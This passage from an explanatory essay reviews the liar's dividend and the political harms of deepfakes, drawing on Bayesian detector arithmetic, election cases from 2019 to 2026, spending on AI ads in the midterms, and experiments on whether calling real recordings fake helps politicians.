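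Public education can enlarge the dividend because people who learn that any video might be fake, but not how to identify the fakes, also become more sceptical of genuine recordings. Chesney and Citron conclude that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". They also expect it to grow because people already distrust the news and tend to accept whatever suits their side. A politician's supporters may use the possibility that a recording is a deepfake as an excuse to ignore it, even if they aren't convinced that it is one. Chesney and Citron think this favours authoritarian leaders in the long run, because the most prominent voices tend to win when people cannot settle what is true.

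Doubt also helps people other than liars. Macron's team used it defensively by planting false documents among its real ones, though the tactic would have worked just as well if the real documents had contained a scandal.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, turn the liar's dividend into a calculation. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how likely a recording is to be genuine once it has passed a deepfake detector. In its simplest form, the formula is:

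P(genuine | passed) = (1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags.

If 300 of 1,000 political recordings are fake, a detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings will pass 665 genuine recordings and 90 fakes. Of the 755 recordings that pass, 88% are genuine. Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as the chance that a recording that passed is fake, which is 12% in this example.

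| Share of recordings that are fake | Chance that one which passed is genuine (detector catches 70% of fakes) | Same, if the detector catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 88% | 96% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |
| 70% | 58% | 80% |
| 90% | 26% | 51% |

Darapaneni and colleagues give three of these figures, 97%, 88% and 96%, and the rest follow from their formula. The dividend grows faster as the share of fakes rises. With the weaker detector, a rise in that share from 10% to 30% lowers the chance that a recording is genuine by about 9 percentage points, while a rise from 70% to 90% lowers it by about 32.

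In the formula, π is the actual share of fakes, but a liar's advantage depends on what people believe that share to be. Suppose that 10% of recordings are fake and a voter thinks 70% are. She will give a recording that has passed the weaker detector a 58% chance of being genuine, when she should give it 97%. A campaign that leads people to overestimate the number of fakes therefore gives liars an advantage that an accurate campaign would not. This qualifies Chesney and Citron's paradox, because the danger comes mainly from education that exaggerates the number of fakes.

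Even an accurate average can mislead, because forgers have more reason to fake a bribe than a dull speech. The share of fakes is therefore probably higher among scandalous recordings than among political recordings in general. Darapaneni and colleagues also concede that most voters do not revise their beliefs this way.

Cameras could attach digital signatures to genuine recordings, which would reduce doubt about signed recordings but increase it about unsigned ones. If 30% of all recordings were fake, the detector caught 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine recordings carried a signature that forgers could not copy, an unsigned recording that passed the detector would have a 69% chance of being genuine, compared with 96% if no recordings were signed. A politician caught on a bystander's unsigned video could then more plausibly claim that it was fake.

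### Where the categories overlap

A single fake can belong to nearly all of Chesney and Citron's categories, and they do not claim that the categories are separate. For example, just before an election, a fake recording might seem to capture a candidate and an election official agreeing to throw away ballots from a mostly Black neighbourhood.

| Category | Why the fake belongs there |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of an individual | It ruins the candidate's reputation, and the official's |
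| Democratic debate | The campaign ends in an argument about an invented event |
| Elections | People vote before anyone can expose it |
| Trust in institutions | Voters stop trusting the election office |
| Social divisions | It sets residents against the candidate's supporters |
| Public safety | Protests may turn violent |
| Journalism | Editors have one night to decide whether to report it |
| National security | Only if a foreign state made it or exploits it |
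| Diplomacy | Only if the fake leads to a dispute with another country |

If people later learn that a recording of one candidate was fake, the next candidate caught in a genuine recording can cite the fake to claim that theirs is fake too. "Deep Fakes" calls this benefit the liar's dividend.

The categories overlap because Chesney and Citron sort harms by several principles at once. Elections are an occasion for using a fake, institutions and journalists are targets, and violence and division are consequences. This suits a warning, because a police chief, an editor and a diplomat can each find the relevant danger, but anyone who added up incidents by category would count the same fake several times.

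Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, groups the harms of false information online by who suffers them: vulnerable individuals, public institutions and, more tentatively, the trust that holds a society together. This grouping is tidier, but the fake about the ballots would still fall into all three groups.

The list is also uneven. After their opening scenarios, Chesney and Citron summarise the dangers to society and include "threats to the economy", but they give the economy no heading. Public safety and journalism get headings but are missing from the summary. They mention economic harm under sabotage, where they discuss failed mergers and lost contracts, and in a brief remark about the cost of panics. None of their scenarios involves a financial market, although a fake central banker announcing a rise in interest rates would suit their argument, because traders act within seconds and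 those who sold at a loss could not undo the sale when the bank denied the announcement.

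## What cases and experiments since 2019 show about harms to society

On 22 May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon caused American share prices to dip by a fraction of one per cent. The image had spread on Twitter, partly through accounts with paid verification badges. The local fire department soon said there had been no explosion, and prices recovered within minutes. The image showed no real person, so it was not strictly a deepfake. Exchanges record prices second by second, which made its effect easy to see. The effects of political deepfakes are much harder to establish, because nobody keeps a comparable record of what voters, soldiers or diplomats believe.

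### Political deepfakes and their effects

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Estimates of the number of calls run from 5,000 to 25,000. The state attorney general's office denounced the recording the day before the vote, and Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. A political consultant admitted commissioning the call and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The call may have kept some voters at home, but nobody has shown how many.

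A recording from Slovakia more closely matches the decisional chokepoint. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, audio circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation, but a ban on campaigning in the last 48 hours made it harder to answer. A similar ban had hindered the people behind the Macron leak, but voters can understand a short recording without explanation. Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points to a party that had led most of the polls. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it, although the case became a popular example of an election swung by a deepfake.

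The best-known wartime deepfake, a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, failed. Hackers put it on the website of a Ukrainian television channel on 16 March 2022, and it also spread on social media. The Ukrainian government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, the head did not quite fit the body, and Zelensky posted a denial within hours. No reports emerged of soldiers surrendering because of it. Experts told NPR that it might be the "tip of the iceberg". *CivicBench* (2026), a study of detecting AI-generated political video, cites the NPR report along with later ones about a deepfake of Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, and a video that "resurrected" Suharto, Indonesia's late dictator. Nobody could have mistaken the Suharto video for a recent recording, so a list of political deepfakes can include videos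 that did not deceive anyone.

In June 2025 someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers. The State Department warned its diplomats in early July, and officials said the attempt had failed. Chesney and Citron's diplomatic scenario depends on public anger, but this impostor approached a few officials privately, much as the fraudsters did at Arup.

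Fake audio of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, came closer to causing the disorder that Chesney and Citron feared. In the recording, which spread in November 2023 just before a large pro-Palestinian march, Khan seemed to disparage the weekend on which Britain commemorates its war dead. Far-right groups shared the audio, and Khan later said that it had almost led to serious disorder. Some of these groups clashed with the police that weekend, but they had other reasons to turn out, and it is unclear how much the recording contributed.

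### Genuine recordings that people called fake

Several people have tried to exploit the liar's dividend, with mixed success. Guy Reffitt was tried for bringing a handgun to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. According to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*, his lawyer argued that some of the evidence might be AI-generated. The jury convicted him. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, said on Twitter that an embarrassing recording was AI-generated, but investigators later established that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares public reactions to Ardol's tweet with reactions to a tweet about an actual deepfake. People trusted Ardol's tweet less, and it seems to have deceived fewer of them, though a comparison of two tweets cannot establish a general rule.

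Donald Trump had less to lose in September 2025, when he said a video of objects flying out of a White House window was AI-generated. His team had already indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press report that *CivicBench* cites.

The most serious case occurred in Gabon, though it isn't clear that anyone lied. President Ali Bongo had been recovering abroad from a stroke when his government released a New Year video for 2019 to show that he was well. Opponents suggested that it was a deepfake, and within days a group of soldiers attempted a coup. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) write in *The Liar's Dividend* that the allegation helped to spur the attempt. It may have, but the soldiers objected to a president who seemed unfit to govern, and a genuine video of a visibly ill man would have given them much the same reason to act.

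Doubt can also force people to prove things nobody would have questioned before. In March 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, posted a "proof of life" video when AI was making people doubt what was real. Such a video can't reassure anyone who already thinks videos of him are fake.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI in advertising far more in the 2026 midterms than in earlier elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, reported in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that at least 164 ads had been made or enhanced with AI by 4 September, up from 33 in May, with spending of just under $80 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, put the spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total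 of only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads.

These figures include all kinds of AI visuals, and only some of the ads were deepfakes. One deepfake, described in eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) describes another from the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. Deepfake ads also attacked Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein, rivals in a Kentucky Republican primary.

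Chesney and Citron worried about a forger who releases a fake just before the polls open. Campaigns and their allies instead bought airtime for AI-made ads, often months before the vote. Many viewers may still not have known the ads were AI-made, because more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The Wesleyan researchers found ads partly by following news reports and searching for disclaimers, so they could have missed convincing fakes that had no disclaimer. Their count is therefore probably least complete for the most deceptive ads.

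Spending shows only what campaigns hoped the ads would do. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral impact was "yet to be seen". The results alone cannot show that impact, because many other things affected each contest. An ad can also do harm without persuading anyone. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that candidates would have to spend more time answering false stories and would have less time for their own message.

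### Counting fakes in an election

Individual incidents show that a harm can happen, but not how often it does. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that harms from AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images are well documented, but that data on their prevalence are limited. The same is true of harms to elections, although a few researchers have tried to count cases.

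In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the election on 28 April. A detector flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, their term for any AI-generated image. The flagged images received only 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The researchers write that most of the deepfakes were benign or non-political, but their figure for those two groups combined is 49.4%.

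They also call their estimate conservative, because the detector caught only 77.9% of the fakes in a test. But it wrongly flagged 0.8% of genuine images too, and such mistakes matter when fakes are rare. If π is the true share of fakes, the detector should flag a share of

0.779π + 0.008(1 − π)

Setting this equal to 5.9% gives a true share of about 6.6%, so the overall estimate is slightly low. On Bluesky, however, the detector flagged only 2.2% of images. The same calculation gives a true share of about 1.8%, and more than a third of the flagged images would be genuine. These corrections are rough because the error rate for genuine images is based on about eight mistakes in 1,057.

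The low view counts are reassuring, but Livernoche and colleagues examined only images, and the New Hampshire and Slovak fakes were audio. The researchers also found that realistic fabricated images, though uncommon, drew more views than most other political fakes, and these are the most likely to mislead.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Like the Canadian study, theirs concerns what circulated rather than how people voted. To show that a deepfake changed votes, researchers would have to compare voters who saw it with similar voters who did not. None of the election cases described here includes this comparison.

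### Do deepfakes deceive more than text?

Researchers can make that comparison in experiments, though usually with invented scandals and participants who know they are in a study. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. Participants found them about as credible as false stories in text or audio.

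Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, seems to contradict this, but Dan measured what people thought of the victim after seeing a fake, while Barari and colleagues compared how credible the fakes were. In Dan's experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for them. Text-only fakes did not. People may doubt a video and still think less of the person in it, as happened in an experiment that Petrova (2026) describes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm, but the experiment Petrova describes suggests that exposing a political fake may not remove all of it, as is also the case with sexual deepfakes.

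Dan's result supports Chesney and Citron's belief that video moves people more than text does, and is better evidence for it than their Pizzagate example. It gives less support to their emphasis on new technology, because conventionally edited videos did as much damage as deepfakes. AI may mainly add convenience, since a deepfake can invent footage of the victim that an editor would have to find.

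### Does crying "fake" protect politicians?

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or a response, written by the researchers, that falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the response emphasised how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

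When people had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, pooled across the experiments. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

Video was much harder to deny. Schiff and colleagues tested each claim against video in 2021 and again in 2022, and only one of the four tests found a clear benefit. In that test, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. The politicians called a video a deepfake but only denied that a written story was true, and people may find it easier to believe that a story is wrong than that somebody faked a video.

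Chesney and Citron expected the liar's dividend to grow as more people learned about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first video experiment to 8% in the second, and a benefit did appear in the second, but it came from blaming opponents. Appealing to uncertainty, which depends more directly on people knowing that recordings can be faked, still had no clear effect on participants who had seen the video.

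The liar's dividend might not depend on deepfakes. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, which presented scandals in text, the appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians who lied about scandals may have done just as well before anyone had heard of deepfakes. Or widespread talk of fakery may now make even a plain denial more believable, a possibility that Schiff and colleagues leave open. They did not vary what participants knew about deepfakes, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

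Politicians also gained support from the other party, not just from their own, where Chesney and Citron expected people to welcome an excuse. When scandals were reported in writing, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. But the shift in the other party was mostly from strong disagreement to plain disagreement, which would win few votes.

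Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that politicians can't benefit from calling a genuine video fake, because participants in the American experiments had already seen some of the clips, and familiar material is easier to believe. In early 2024 the researchers showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two little-known American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was alleged to have been drunk. The politician then either apologised or called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, politicians who called it a deepfake scored on average 1.22 points higher than those who apologised, a difference of roughly one standard deviation.

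That is a very large effect, but the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work is a confession, and it may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 of the 1.22 points, about a sixth, arose because the lie made people more inclined to think the video was fake. The slurred speech was also presumably in a foreign language for most participants, which may have made the lie easier to accept.

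| Experiment | Form of the scandal | Compared with | Benefit of crying "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021–22 | Text | Silence | 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | Text | Apology | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | Video | Silence | None detected |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2022 | Video | Silence | 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents, none detected for appealing to uncertainty |
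| Grohmann and colleagues, 2024 | Video | Apology | About one standard deviation |

The German result therefore does not overturn the American ones, but it does show that a politician caught on video may do better by lying than by apologising. There is also some evidence that voters sometimes believe real footage is fake without a politician telling them so. When Barari and colleagues asked people to tell real videos from fakes, participants often mistook authentic footage for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

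### Trust in the news

In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published the first prominent evidence that deepfakes might erode trust. They showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama, one of which revealed the trick. The deceptive versions did not fool more people than the one with the explanation, but they left more people uncertain, and uncertain people trusted news on social media less. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned only the videos, so people who already distrusted social media may have been less sure of what they saw.

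Later experiments have not found that false claims of fakery damage trust in the media generally. Schiff and colleagues found no effect on trust when they compared such claims with silence from the politician. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but the apology could have raised trust by confirming that the press was right. Grohmann and colleagues found no difference in trust between a false claim of fakery and an apology. People in their experiment who thought the genuine video was fake trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and either could have caused the other.

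Poll results are more pessimistic than the experimental results. In a Marist poll from March 2026, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The poll measured expectations, not whether people had been deceived. The experiments measured reactions to one claim within minutes, so they could have missed a slow loss of trust over years of such claims. Trust may also have been too low already to fall much further, since only 23% to 33% of people in the American control groups said they trusted the media. Polls can't show how much of that distrust comes from deepfakes, because Americans were losing trust in the news long before deepfakes existed.

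### Predictions without a well-documented case

Some of Chesney and Citron's predictions still seem to have no well-documented case. No deepfake is known to have wrecked a summit or a treaty, provoked an attack on soldiers by faking an atrocity, or started a scandal over an invented surveillance programme. No one has shown that a deepfake decided a national election.

The lack of known cases is better evidence that a harm is rare for some harms than for others. Governments and reporters would have had strong reasons to investigate a deepfake that wrecked a summit, so the lack of a known case suggests that such events are at least rare. But when an editor decides not to run a genuine video because it might be fake, there is usually no public record of the decision, so that harm could be common.
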